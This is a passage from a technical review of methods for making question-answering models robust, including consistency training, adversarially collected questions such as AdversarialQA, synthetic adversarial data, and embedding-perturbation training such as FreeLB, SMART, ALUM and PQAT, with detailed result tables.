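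On MuSiQue, 92.7% of pairs of answers agreed after Con-RAG training, but only 25% of answers to the original questions were correct, so most of the agreement must have been between wrong answers. The search may often have failed to find the necessary passages, in which case training on reworded questions would not have helped.

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-3B on TriviaQA with a reward for agreement alone, for correctness alone, and for both together. Rewarding agreement alone raised exact match from 42.0 to 51.5, which they take as evidence that consistency training improves accuracy. But the share of answers that contained the reference answer rose only from 58.0% to 59.0%, so the model had mostly learned to phrase its answers more like the reference. Rewarding correctness alone raised this share to 60.4%, and rewarding both raised it to 68.0%.

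Training the language model addresses only part of the instability in a system that searches for its own passages. Before any fine-tuning, Llama's answers to different wordings of a TriviaQA question agreed 88.5% of the time when the passages were the same, but 77.8% when the system searched separately for each wording. On average, the passages found for two wordings overlapped by only about a third.

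*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* also measures how inaccurate paraphrases affect results. When the paraphrasing model was given the correct answer, the untrained Llama's exact match on HotpotQA was almost the same for paraphrased questions (36.4) as for the originals (37.0). Without the answer, exact match on the paraphrases fell to 27.4. In one case, the paraphrasing model changed a question about a person's nationality into one about ethnic background. Most of the apparent oversensitivity in the second test therefore probably came from paraphrases that changed the question's meaning. Gan and Ng's network was not given the answers either, and no human checked the 25,000 questions it added to each training set.

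## Does training on questions written to fool a model help?

Training on questions that people wrote to fool a model makes models much better at answering other questions of that kind. Accuracy on the original benchmark barely drops, as long as the training data still includes the original questions. On most other reading-comprehension datasets, though, training on the same number of ordinary questions helps more.

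### Writing questions against a model

Gan and Ng wrote the Adv-Q questions by hand without querying a model. In adversarial data collection, the writer sees a model's answer immediately and can try again if the model answered correctly. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) paid crowdworkers to write questions this way about passages from SQuAD.

A worker reads a passage, writes a question and highlights the answer in the text. The model then answers the question. If the F1 between the two answers is above 40%, the model wins and the worker has to try another question. Otherwise, the question goes into the dataset. The threshold is low so that a worker can't win just because the model answered "New York City" instead of "New York".

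A model can also lose because the question is bad or the worker highlighted the wrong words. Bartolo and colleagues therefore gave each validation and test question to three other people and kept it only if at least one of them gave a matching answer. Between 12% and 17% failed this check. The researchers did not check the training questions this way, although they reviewed samples of each worker's questions and threw out the work of unreliable workers. Some training questions probably still have wrong or doubtful answers.

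Bartolo and colleagues repeated the process with three models trained on SQuAD: BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. For each model, they collected 10,000 questions for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The three collections together make up the AdversarialQA dataset. Workers fooled BiDAF on 59.4% of their attempts, BERT on 47.1% and RoBERTa on 44.0%.

The workers largely avoided questions that a model could answer by matching words. In samples of 100 questions, 57% of SQuAD questions used almost the same words as the part of the passage that answered them, compared with 8% of those written to fool BiDAF. The questions were harder for people too. One person's answers scored 78.5 F1 on the test questions written to fool BiDAF and 73.7 on those written to fool RoBERTa.

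### Scores after training on each set

The table gives RoBERTa's F1 after training on different sets of questions, averaged over ten runs. The 10,000 SQuAD questions in the first row are about the same passages as the adversarial ones. The last three columns show results on the AdversarialQA test sets, each named after the model that workers tried to fool.

| Training questions | SQuAD | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa |
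|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| 10,000 against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| 10,000 against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| 10,000 against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |
| All of SQuAD | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| All of SQuAD, 10,000 against RoBERTa | 86.5 | 70.6 | 59.5 | 45.9 |
| All of SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 86.9 | 74.1 | 65.1 | 52.7 |

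Replacing SQuAD training questions with adversarial ones lowered F1 on SQuAD by 2.8 to 10.7 points, and the loss was larger when workers had written the questions to fool a stronger model. Adding adversarial questions to the full SQuAD training set caused no loss. BERT's scores follow the same pattern.

Questions written against a weak model were still useful for training a stronger one. On the questions hardest for RoBERTa, training on questions written against BiDAF worked almost as well as training on those written against RoBERTa (39.9 versus 41.0). But BiDAF did worse after training on 10,000 questions written against it than after training on SQuAD questions. It scored 11.6 instead of 15.7 on test questions of the same kind, and its F1 on SQuAD was 20.9 instead of 54.3.

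Gains on these test sets can look larger than they are, because the sets contain only questions that a particular copy of a model got wrong. The copy of RoBERTa that the workers faced scored 5.9 F1 on its own test set. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained RoBERTa on the same SQuAD data with different random seeds, it scored 26.7. The fair baseline is therefore 26.7, and adding the RoBERTa questions to the training data raises that score by 19.2 points.

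### A comparison with new ordinary questions

Adding 10,000 new questions of any kind to SQuAD might have helped. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) tests how much the model's presence matters. The study randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions against BERT, against ELECTRA, or with no model. All three groups wrote five questions for each of the same 10,000 passages and received the same base pay. Workers who wrote against a model also earned a bonus for each question it got wrong.

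The researchers then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. The first contained questions that had fooled BERT. For each passage, the second had the same number of questions as the first, but drawn from all five that workers had written against BERT, whether or not they had fooled it. The third had the same number of ordinary questions about each passage.

The table gives F1 for RoBERTa. The original data is 23,100 questions from Natural Questions. The last two columns are averages of the scores on each dataset, covering the three parts of AdversarialQA and the twelve datasets of MRQA, a competition on how well models handle unfamiliar data.

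| Training questions | Original benchmark | AdversarialQA | MRQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that fooled BERT | 55.1 | 45.5 | 51.0 |
| Any written against BERT | 64.9 | 46.2 | 55.6 |
| Ordinary | 62.8 | 36.8 | 57.5 |
| Original data | 80.5 | 37.5 | 59.1 |
| Original, those that fooled BERT | 80.0 | 50.0 | 55.8 |
| Original, any written against BERT | 80.3 | 49.7 | 60.3 |
| Original, ordinary | 80.4 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

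Training on adversarial questions gave scores 7 to 9 points higher than training on ordinary ones on AdversarialQA, but lower scores on average on MRQA. The clearest exception within MRQA was DROP, which involves a lot of numerical reasoning. Training on questions written against BERT, whether or not they fooled it, gave 51.2 F1 on DROP, compared with 38.9 for ordinary questions. But the workers who wrote DROP's questions were also asked to write ones that a model would fail, so it is not an ordinary test.

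The results are less favourable for BERT. On nine of the twelve MRQA datasets, it scored significantly better after training on ordinary questions than after training on questions that had fooled it. On AdversarialQA, its average F1 was only about one point higher after training on questions written to fool it, whether or not they had succeeded, than after training on ordinary ones.

Questions that had fooled BERT were usually worse training data than a random sample of the questions written to fool it. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that a writer's attempt to fool the model may matter more than whether the attempt succeeds. Wrong labels are another possible cause. If a worker highlights the wrong answer, a model that answers correctly will appear to fail. About 13,600 of the 50,000 questions fooled BERT. If 5% of the 50,000 had a wrong answer attached and BERT appeared to fail on all of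 them, they would make up 18% of the 13,600. Other workers checked about a fifth of the questions, which should have removed some of these errors but not all.

Trying to fool a model also changes what people ask about. Of the 1,130 ordinary validation questions, 148 began with "when", compared with 50 of the 1,130 that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers had little reason to ask for them. A model trained only on questions that fooled earlier models therefore gets less practice with common, easy questions.

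### Generating the questions automatically

Paying people to outwit a model is expensive, so a follow-up study led by Bartolo, *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), used AdversarialQA to train a program that writes more questions in the same style. The program works in four steps:

1. It takes a passage from SQuAD's training data or, in a larger version, from elsewhere in Wikipedia.
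2. A version of RoBERTa gives every span in the passage a probability of being the answer to some question. The most probable spans go on to the next step.
3. BART, a language model that generates text, writes one question for each span. It learned to do so from AdversarialQA and 10,000 SQuAD questions.
4. Six question-answering models try the new question. If at least five give the intended answer, the program keeps the question. If fewer do but at least two models agree with each other, their answer becomes the new label. If no two agree, the program discards the question.

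The last step made a large difference. It raised the F1 score of a RoBERTa model trained only on generated questions from 32.4 to 45.9 on the test questions written against RoBERTa.

But this filter does the opposite of what Bartolo's crowdworkers did. It removes questions on which existing models disagree completely and favours those that most of them can answer. The generated questions are therefore adversarial mainly in style, though the style does seem to help. When BART learned from 10,000 questions written against BiDAF, training on its unfiltered output gave 32.5 F1 on the RoBERTa test set, compared with 22.3 when BART learned from 10,000 SQuAD questions. The score on SQuAD was slightly worse, at 80.4 against 82.6.

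For the final models, the researchers trained RoBERTa on 314,811 generated questions, then on SQuAD and AdversarialQA. The larger version of the training data added 1.5 million generated questions about other Wikipedia passages. The table gives each model's F1 on AdversarialQA and, in the last column, how often people fooled it in a new experiment.

| Training data | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa | Fooled by people |
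|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 64.2 | 43.3 | 26.4 | 20.7% |
| SQuAD, AdversarialQA | 73.9 | 64.8 | 53.1 | 17.6% |
| Both, generated questions | 76.0 | 68.3 | 58.0 | 8.8% |
| Both, larger generated set | 76.2 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 12.3% |

In this experiment, the researchers randomly assigned each crowdworker to one of the four models without telling them which. Workers could write up to 50 questions each and earned a bonus for every valid question the model answered wrongly. An expert checked each apparent failure. The rate in the table is the share of each worker's questions that fooled the model, averaged over workers so that a few prolific workers could not dominate the result.

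Training on AdversarialQA doubled RoBERTa's F1 on the hardest test set, but people still fooled it almost as often as before. Training on generated questions as well then halved the rate at which people fooled it, from 17.6% to 8.8%. Only 30 to 40 workers tested each model, and they fooled a second model trained on generated questions 12.3% of the time, though its score on AdversarialQA was nearly the same. Differences of a few points could therefore be chance, but the halving is harder to explain that way.

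The same study used CheckList, a collection of simple tests of particular skills, to measure how small changes to the input affected the models. Adding a random sentence to the passage caused failures in 14.9% of cases after training on SQuAD, 14.5% after AdversarialQA was added to the training data and 6.3% after the generated questions were added. Swapping letters in the question caused failures in 12.5%, 12.8% and 7.0% of cases. So the human-written questions gave no measurable protection against irrelevant text or typing errors, but the far larger generated set reduced both kinds of failure. The added sentences were random, which makes them a milder test than AddSent.

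The effect on accuracy on ordinary questions is less clear. RoBERTa's F1 on the full SQuAD validation set rose from 90.2 to 94.3 when the generated questions were added to its training. However, Bartolo and colleagues had earlier reached 93.6 with SQuAD training alone, so the 90.2 baseline may have been poorly trained. ELECTRA's F1 on SQuAD rose only from 88.5 to 88.6 in a single run, while its score on the questions written against RoBERTa rose from 58.0 to 61.0.

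Training on the generated questions improved RoBERTa's results on nine of the twelve MRQA datasets. The researchers report no significant loss on the other three, but training on the larger generated set lowered F1 on TriviaQA from 70.8 to 65.5.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Many of the favourable results come from comparing a model trained on SQuAD plus adversarial questions with one trained on SQuAD alone, which had seen fewer questions. Kaushik and colleagues instead compared training on adversarial questions with training on an equal number of new ordinary ones.

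Adding questions written to fool BERT to the original data raised RoBERTa's average on MRQA from 59.1 to 60.3, which suggests better generalisation, but adding ordinary questions raised it to 61.4. Someone with a fixed number of questions to collect would therefore do slightly better on MRQA with ordinary ones, which also cost less to collect.

Bartolo and colleagues also found that, for the same number of questions, training on SQuAD questions gave better results on SQuAD than training on adversarial questions. On Natural Questions, however, RoBERTa scored 66.9 F1 after training on questions written against BiDAF, compared with 62.8 after training on the same number of SQuAD questions and 61.6 after training on questions written against RoBERTa. Writing questions against a weaker model may produce better training data for general use because workers can ask a wider range of questions.

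The number of rounds may also matter. Kaushik's workers all faced a fixed model, so they could keep exploiting the same weaknesses. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds of collection and retrained the model after each. Their workers wrote statements, and the model had to judge whether a given paragraph implied them. For comparison, other workers wrote statements against a fixed model or without a model.

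Ordinary data gave the best accuracy during the first four rounds, but its benefit soon levelled off. After 20 rounds, training on statements written to fool a model that was updated between rounds led to 26% fewer errors than training on ordinary data. This advantage was not limited to adversarial tests, since experts had written the nearly 1,000 test statements without a model. But all the training and test statements were about the same ten paragraphs. The experiment suggests that a single round may be too few, but it doesn't show whether the benefit would carry over to new passages or to question answering.

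### Language models as question writers

Recent projects have used human-written adversarial questions more to evaluate models than to train them. *GRACE* (2025) compares how well models and people judge their own chances of being right, and *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studies when people should rely on a model's answer.

A language model can write the training questions instead of a person. In *Agentic Adversarial QA for Improving Domain-Specific LLMs*, Grari, Tomoiagă and colleagues (2025) gave a strong model and a weaker one the same legal contract and question. The strong model compared the answers, suggested how to make the question expose more of the weaker model's mistakes, and rewrote it. After several rounds, the researchers fine-tuned the weaker model, Llama 3 8B, on the final questions with the strong model's answers.

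The test used 491 questions about three contracts. Average accuracy was 69.5% without extra training, 75.8% after training on difficult questions that the strong model wrote without seeing the weaker model's answers, and 82.7% after training on the targeted questions. The targeted set was about a third smaller than the set of difficult questions, so its advantage did not come from more text.

In this study, training on adversarial questions helped more than training on other newly written questions. But the training and test questions concerned the same contracts, and the researchers did not test other documents or general reading comprehension. Their method also treats the strong model's answers as correct. If the strong model gets a clause wrong that the weaker model gets right, the rewriting step will treat the disagreement as a weakness to exploit, and fine-tuning will train the weaker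 model to give the wrong answer.

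## Does perturbing word embeddings make a model more robust, or only more accurate?

Training on slightly altered embeddings usually raises BERT's and RoBERTa's scores by about 0.5 to 2.5 points on ordinary questions and by about 1.4 to 5 points on passages with distractors. In some experiments, nearly all of the gain on passages with distractors seems to come from better reading in general rather than from specific resistance to distractors. A program computes the alterations from the model's gradients, so nobody has to write or check new text.

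### Finding the most harmful small change

A model turns every word piece of the question and passage into an embedding. Join these embeddings into one long vector, *x*, and let *r* be a change to it. The aim is to find the *r* that raises the loss most without being longer than a limit, ε. Nobody can try every possible change, so Yang and colleagues, in their 2019 experiments with BERT, replaced the loss near *x* with a straight-line approximation:

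$$L(x+r,\,y)\approx L(x,y)+g\cdot r,\qquad g=\nabla_x L(x,y)$$

The gradient *g* gives the rate at which the loss rises as each number in *x* increases, with the model's weights held constant. The first term on the right does not depend on *r*, so the most harmful change is the one with the largest dot product with *g*. Among changes of a given length, that is the one pointing in the same direction as *g*:

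$$r=\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

Dividing *g* by its length leaves only its direction. The same ε would be a large change to short embeddings and a tiny one to long embeddings, so Yang and colleagues also multiply by the length of *x*:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\epsilon\,\lVert x\rVert\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

If an embedding has only two numbers, (3, 4), the gradient is (1, 0) and ε is 0.01, the embedding's length is √(3² + 4²) = 5 and the change has length 0.01 × 5 = 0.05. The gradient points along the first number, so the altered embedding is (3.05, 4). According to the approximation, this raises the loss by 0.05. Changing the second number by the same amount would not affect the loss.

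The model then trains on the clean and altered inputs together, minimising

$$L(x,y)+L(x_{\text{adv}},y)$$

Yang and colleagues set the perturbation size ε to 0.01 for SQuAD and 0.001 for RACE. Each update needs a second forward and backward pass, so training takes roughly twice as long.

Random changes of the same size would take less computation but be much weaker. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the gradient, as Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) point out in *Small Data, Big Noise*. The longest SQuAD inputs in the 2019 experiments had 416 word pieces, and BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, uses 768 numbers for each. That makes 319,488 dimensions, so a random change typically has only about 1/565 of its length along the gradient and, to a first approximation, barely alters the loss.

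### Taking several steps

The straight-line approximation gets worse as the change gets longer. Projected gradient ascent corrects for this by taking several short steps and recomputing the gradient after each one:

$$r_{t+1}=\Pi\!\left(r_t+\alpha\,\frac{g_t}{\lVert g_t\rVert}\right)$$

Here α is the step length and *g*ₜ is the gradient at the current altered input. The projection Π leaves the total change as it is unless it exceeds the limit, in which case Π shrinks it to the limit and keeps its direction.

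Suppose the change to the embedding (3, 4) can have a length of at most 0.05, and each step has a length of 0.03. The first step, along (1, 0), gives a change of (0.03, 0). If the gradient there points along (0.6, 0.8), the second step brings the total change to (0.048, 0.024), which has a length of about 0.054. This is over the limit, so the projection shrinks it to about (0.045, 0.022), and the altered embedding is (3.045, 4.022). Extra steps find changes that are more harmful, but each step needs another pass through the network.

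### Virtual adversarial training

The procedure so far looks for changes that make the correct answer less likely. Virtual adversarial training looks for changes that move the model's predictions furthest from its predictions on the original input, whether or not those were right. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two probability distributions *P* and *Q* is

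$$\text{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

For example, suppose a model gives "gravity" a probability of 0.8 as the start of the answer and another word 0.2. After a change to the embeddings, it gives each word 0.5. The divergence is 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. If the probabilities had stayed the same, the divergence would be 0.

The divergence is at its minimum at the original input, so its gradient there is zero and gives no direction to follow. The method therefore takes a tiny random step first and computes the gradient from there. Training adds the resulting divergence to the loss, so the model learns to keep its predictions steady.

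The divergence term can be computed without the correct answer, so it also works on unlabelled questions. But it has the same weakness as a consistency score. If the model's original prediction is wrong, the term trains the model to keep making the same mistake, and only the ordinary loss pushes it towards the right answer.

### Clean accuracy in BERT

The table shows Yang and colleagues' results on the SQuAD 1.1 development set. For the last two rows, they applied virtual adversarial training to the unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0, treating them as unlabelled data.

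| Training | BERT-base: exact match | BERT-base: F1 | BERT-large: exact match | BERT-large: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2 | 88.7 | 84.9 | 91.4 |
| Adversarial | 83.6 | 90.2 | 86.0 | 92.2 |
| Virtual adversarial | 83.5 | 90.2 | 86.1 | 92.2 |
| Virtual, unanswerable questions only | 82.8 | 89.9 | 85.3 | 91.9 |
| Adversarial, and virtual on unanswerable questions | 83.5 | 90.2 | 86.1 | 92.4 |

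Both methods raised F1 by 1.5 points with BERT-base and 0.8 points with BERT-large. Exact match rose more than F1, so part of the gain came from correcting the start and end points of answers that were already nearly right.

The most surprising gain came from unanswerable questions. These SQuAD 1.1 models could not abstain, so no response to such a question could be correct. Training BERT-base to make steadier predictions on those questions still raised its F1 on ordinary ones by 1.2 points. Much of the gain on ordinary questions therefore seems to come from smoothing the model's predictions, without new information about right answers.

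The gains carried over to other kinds of reading comprehension. On RACE, adversarial training raised BERT-base from 66.4% to 68.3% and BERT-large from 70.5% to 72.4%. On SQuAD 2.0, it raised BERT-large from 81.9 to 83.7 F1, taking the best of three runs for each kind of training. When Yang and colleagues also added automatically generated unanswerable questions to the training data, adversarial training still added 1.0 point.

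### Distractors and error reduction

Yang and colleagues also tested BERT-large on AddSent and AddOneSent, using the combined method in the last row of the table above. They compared error reductions, which measure each gain as a share of the distance from the original score to 100. On AddSent, for example, F1 started at 61.0, 39.0 points short of 100, and rose by 2.5 points, an error reduction of 6.4%.

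| BERT-large | Clean F1 | AddSent F1 | AddOneSent F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.4 | 61.0 | 71.1 |
| Combined method | 92.4 | 63.5 | 72.5 |
| Error reduction | 11.6% | 6.4% | 4.8% |

The paper reports the clean error reduction as 13.2%. That figure seems to divide the gain by the new score's distance from 100, 7.6, whereas the other two reductions use the old score's distance. Using the old score here too gives 1.0/8.6, or 11.6%. The correction does not change Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the higher AddSent score comes mainly from better reading in general, because training still removed a larger share of the errors on clean questions than on questions with distractors.

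The comparison with KAR, a 2018 reading network that draws on the WordNet dictionary, supports this. KAR scored 83.5 on clean questions, 8.9 points below the perturbed BERT-large, but almost matched it on AddOneSent, with 72.3. Adding a distractor lowered KAR's score by 11.2 points and BERT-large's by 19.9. Knowledge of synonyms and antonyms seems to help a model detect that a distractor has changed the question, and perturbing embeddings adds no such knowledge.

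Error reduction is a demanding test of robustness. If a model becomes a better reader but no better at rejecting distractors, its AddSent score might rise by only about as many points as its clean score. BERT-large would then have scored 62.0 on AddSent, but it scored 63.5. The extra 1.5 points could reflect some protection. On AddOneSent the extra gain was 0.4 points, equivalent to about four of the test's 1,000 questions. By either standard the protection is small, since AddSent's distractors still lowered the model's score by nearly 29 points.

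### Rare words

Yang and colleagues suggest that perturbation raises accuracy on clean data by improving the embeddings of rare words. These words get few updates during training, so their embeddings may be poor. Training on points around those embeddings as well could compensate.

They tested the idea on SQuAD 2.0. They defined rare words as the 10,000 least frequent words in the training set and sorted the development questions by the share of rare words in the question and passage. Each F1 score is an average over three BERT-large models.

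| Share of rare words | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 85.4 | 86.3 | 0.9 |
| 1–2% | 85.0 | 86.1 | 1.1 |
| 2–3% | 84.1 | 85.6 | 1.5 |
| 3–5% | 83.9 | 85.2 | 1.3 |
| Over 5% | 82.4 | 84.6 | 2.2 |

The gain was largest where rare words were most common, but most of this trend comes from unanswerable questions, where the gain grew steadily from 0.5 to 2.6 points. On answerable questions it went up and down, from 1.3 points in the first group to 0.8 in the fourth and 1.9 in the last. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model has to check the whole passage before deciding that a question has no answer, so a poorly understood word anywhere in the passage can mislead the model.

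Rare words may not be the cause, though. Passages with many unusual words are probably harder in other ways, and a method that improves reading in general may help more on harder passages. Comparing the embeddings before and after training would have tested the explanation more directly.

### Separate changes for passages and questions

The 2019 method alters each occurrence of a word separately. If "rock" appears three times in a passage and once in the question, it gets four unrelated changes. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2021) introduced PQAT in *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings*. It applies one shared change to all occurrences of a word in the passage and another to those in the question.

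PQAT keeps two tables, one for passages and one for questions, each with a row for every word piece in the vocabulary. It works as follows:

1. The program looks up each word of the passage in the passage table and each word of the question in the question table, and adds the rows it finds to the ordinary embeddings.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss for each row. The row for "rock" in the passage table combines the gradients from every "rock" in the passage.
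3. It moves each row along its own gradient, by a distance proportional to the length of the word's embedding.
4. It repeats the first three steps once, then updates the model's weights using the gradients from both rounds.

The researchers rescale the tables and carry them over from one batch of questions to the next. They discard the tables after training, so the finished model is no larger or slower than usual.

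In the next table, the standard method also takes two steps but changes each occurrence separately. The scores are F1 for RoBERTa-base, averaged over four training runs, with the error reduction in brackets.

| Training | Clean | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 59.7 | 68.8 |
| Standard perturbation | 92.1 (7.1%) | 63.2 (8.7%) | 72.6 (12.2%) |
| PQAT | 92.3 (9.4%) | 64.7 (12.4%) | 73.6 (15.4%) |

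This time both methods removed a larger share of errors on questions with distractors than on clean questions. They also narrowed the gap between scores on the two kinds of question. Adding a distractor in AddSent lowered RoBERTa's score by 31.8 points after ordinary training, 28.9 after standard perturbation and 27.6 after PQAT.

The verdict is more favourable partly because AddSent F1 rose by 3.5 to 5.0 points, compared with 2.5 in 2019. Clean F1 also rose less, by 0.6 to 0.8 points instead of 1.0, which made the test easier to pass. If standard perturbation had removed 11.6% of RoBERTa's clean errors, as the combined method did for BERT-large, it would have failed the test, because it removed only 8.7% of the AddSent errors.

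The experiments differ in too many ways to say why the AddSent gains grew. The 2021 study used a different, smaller model, took two steps instead of one, and left out the unlabelled questions. Its averages over four runs are also more reliable than the 2019 scores, which came from the single best model tested.

PQAT adds modestly to the gain from standard perturbation. On SQuAD 1.1, exact match rose from 84.72 to 85.64 with standard perturbation and to 85.87 with PQAT, with standard deviations between runs of 0.15 and 0.08. PQAT's extra gain on AddSent was larger, at 1.5 points. When the embeddings of "rock" in the passage and in the question move in different directions, they no longer match exactly, which might teach the model to rely less on shared words. Yang and colleagues do not test this explanation, and they give no spread between runs for the AddSent scores.

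PQAT improved clean accuracy on all four datasets tested, including with the larger version of RoBERTa. HotpotQA's joint F1 measures both the answer and the choice of supporting sentences.

| Model | SQuAD 1.1 F1 | SQuAD 2.0 F1 | HotpotQA joint F1 | RACE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 91.54 → 92.33 | 83.18 → 84.79 | 69.30 → 70.40 | 74.75 → 76.32 |
| RoBERTa-large | 93.90 → 94.34 | 88.86 → 89.49 | 73.93 → 74.63 | 84.66 → 86.02 |

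Training on distractor sentences protects a model far better against AddSent than PQAT, which adds no distractors. Training on AddSentDiverse brought BERT-base to 80.4 on AddSent. PQAT's gain on AddOneSent is closer to the gain models got from training on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions when they could not abstain.

### FreeLB, SMART and ALUM

Later work often starts from three other methods from 2019 and 2020. They perturb embeddings in much the same way but differ in what they do with the result.

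Ordinary projected gradient ascent takes several passes to find a harmful change to the embeddings, then trains the model only on the final change. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) trains the model on the intermediate changes too. Each backward pass that yields a gradient for the embeddings also yields one for the weights with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these weight gradients over all the steps and makes a single update, as if the batch were several times larger. InfoBERT, which adds mutual-information terms to the loss, also uses FreeLB.

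Zhu and colleagues were more interested in accuracy than security, and did not test distractors or SQuAD-style answers. Their closest test to reading comprehension was ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams, with ten documents retrieved by search for each question. FreeLB raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy from 84.13% to 84.81% on the easier questions and from 64.44% to 65.36% on the harder ones.

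*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) uses a form of virtual adversarial training that sums the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions in both directions. It also penalises each update for moving the model's predictions far from those of the previous version, so that fine-tuning doesn't erase what the model learned in pre-training. Jiang and colleagues mainly tested it on classifying sentences and pairs of sentences.

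ALUM applies virtual adversarial training during pre-training, when BERT learns to fill in missing words. Several words can often fill a gap reasonably well, and in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) found that keeping the model's predictions steady when its word embeddings were perturbed worked better than requiring it to predict the original word. They used ALUM for the second half of BERT-base's pre-training, then fine-tuned the model on SQuAD without adversarial training.

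Perturbation takes extra computing time, and spending that time on ordinary training could also improve a model. Liu and colleagues therefore trained another BERT for 1.6 million ordinary steps instead of 1 million, which took about as long as ALUM. The table gives F1, with ALUM's error reduction relative to this longer-trained model in brackets.

| Pre-training | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 | AddSent | AddOneSent |
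|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5 | 76.5 | 54.0 | 64.8 |
| Ordinary, longer | 89.6 | 77.8 | 56.2 | 65.7 |
| ALUM | 90.8 (11.5%) | 80.2 (10.8%) | 60.4 (9.6%) | 69.8 (12.0%) |

Longer training alone produced nearly half of the 2.3-point gain on SQuAD 1.1. Most studies of perturbation during fine-tuning don't test longer training alone, so some of their gains in ordinary accuracy may also come from extra computation.

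Liu and colleagues conclude that ALUM improves both accuracy and robustness. It raised AddSent F1 by 4.2 points over the longer-trained model, but it removed about the same share of errors on all four tests, as one would expect if the model had improved at reading comprehension in general.

RoBERTa-large gained about 3 points on AddSent and 2 on AddOneSent after further pre-training with ALUM. The printed F1 scores are lower than the exact-match scores, which is impossible, so the two are probably swapped. If so, F1 rose from 72.3 to 75.5 on AddSent and from 79.3 to 81.4 on AddOneSent. These tests did not include a comparison model with the same amount of further ordinary pre-training.

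### Why a small change is neither a paraphrase nor a distractor

Zhu and colleagues argue that an attack on embeddings is strictly stronger than one on text, because it can make changes that no real words could produce. This holds only for text changes that fall within the limit on *r*. A distractor never does, because it adds a dozen or so word pieces to the passage, whereas a perturbation only shifts the vectors of the existing words, keeping their number and order. The set S(x) in the min-max formula therefore contains no passage with an added sentence, however large ε is.

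Swapping one word for another is closer to a perturbation, but it usually moves the word's embedding too far. With an ε of 0.01, the perturbation moves the whole input vector by 1% of its length. Even if all of that movement went into a single word of a 416-piece passage, and all the embeddings had the same length, the word's embedding would move by only about 20% of its length. Two embeddings that close together have a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Most synonyms are probably further apart than that.

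Raising ε would bring more synonyms into range, but also words like "ABC" and "NBC", which have similar embeddings and different meanings. The limit is the same in all directions, so it can't include the harmless replacements and exclude the others. Raising ε still wouldn't cover paraphrases that change the word order or the number of words.

Typing errors can also cause large jumps in a sentence's embedding. Cohen and colleagues plotted sentence embeddings before and after small edits and found that most stayed near the original when a whole word was changed, but many did not when a single letter was changed. Deleting a letter can make the model split a word into different pieces with unrelated embeddings. The plot has only two dimensions, so sentences that look close together may be far apart in the full space. This makes the result for whole words less certain than the result for letters.

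Training a model on perturbed word embeddings can improve its performance on real distractors, as it did for RoBERTa, but the training objective doesn't guarantee this. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), adversarial training works against the types of attack included in training. For embedding methods, these are small changes to the embeddings of existing words.

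### Recent tests on generative models

Some current research perturbs the embeddings of large language models for a different purpose. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026), for example, does this to make models resist prompts designed to produce harmful responses. That goal is very different from the one in reading comprehension, where a model should keep giving a correct answer.

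Cohen and colleagues tested question answering directly. They fine-tuned small Llama models on just 200 examples using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. One model answered SQuAD questions and the other answered questions about tweets from the TweetQA dataset. The researchers then added noise to the test inputs by swapping, deleting or misspelling words.

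They compared FreeLB and SMART with random noise in the embeddings and with a text-based method of their own. In the text-based method, GPT-5.2 writes several variants of each training example, with typing errors, paraphrases or changes of style that should not change the answer. In each pass through the data, the program computes the model's loss on every variant and trains the model on the one with the highest loss. The table shows exact match for SQuAD and F1 for TweetQA.

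| Training | SQuAD: clean | SQuAD: words swapped | SQuAD: homophones | TweetQA: clean | TweetQA: letters deleted | TweetQA: words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.92 | 32.44 | 47.28 | 68.09 | 51.56 | 56.06 |
| Random noise | 59.72 | 32.72 | 48.08 | 69.34 | 55.13 | 54.30 |
| FreeLB | 57.00 | 31.64 | 44.04 | 76.57 | 60.59 | 60.79 |
| SMART | 52.64 | 28.44 | 40.52 | 66.71 | 49.54 | 51.13 |
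| Text variants | 59.84 | 35.08 | 52.20 | 80.81 | 65.55 | 64.15 |

On SQuAD, FreeLB and SMART lowered every score, including the clean one, while training with random noise did slightly better than ordinary training. On TweetQA, FreeLB raised clean F1 by 8.5 points, while SMART again lowered it. FreeLB's gain looks like a general improvement, since FreeLB removed 27% of the errors on clean tweets, 19% on tweets with deleted letters and 11% on tweets with deleted words.

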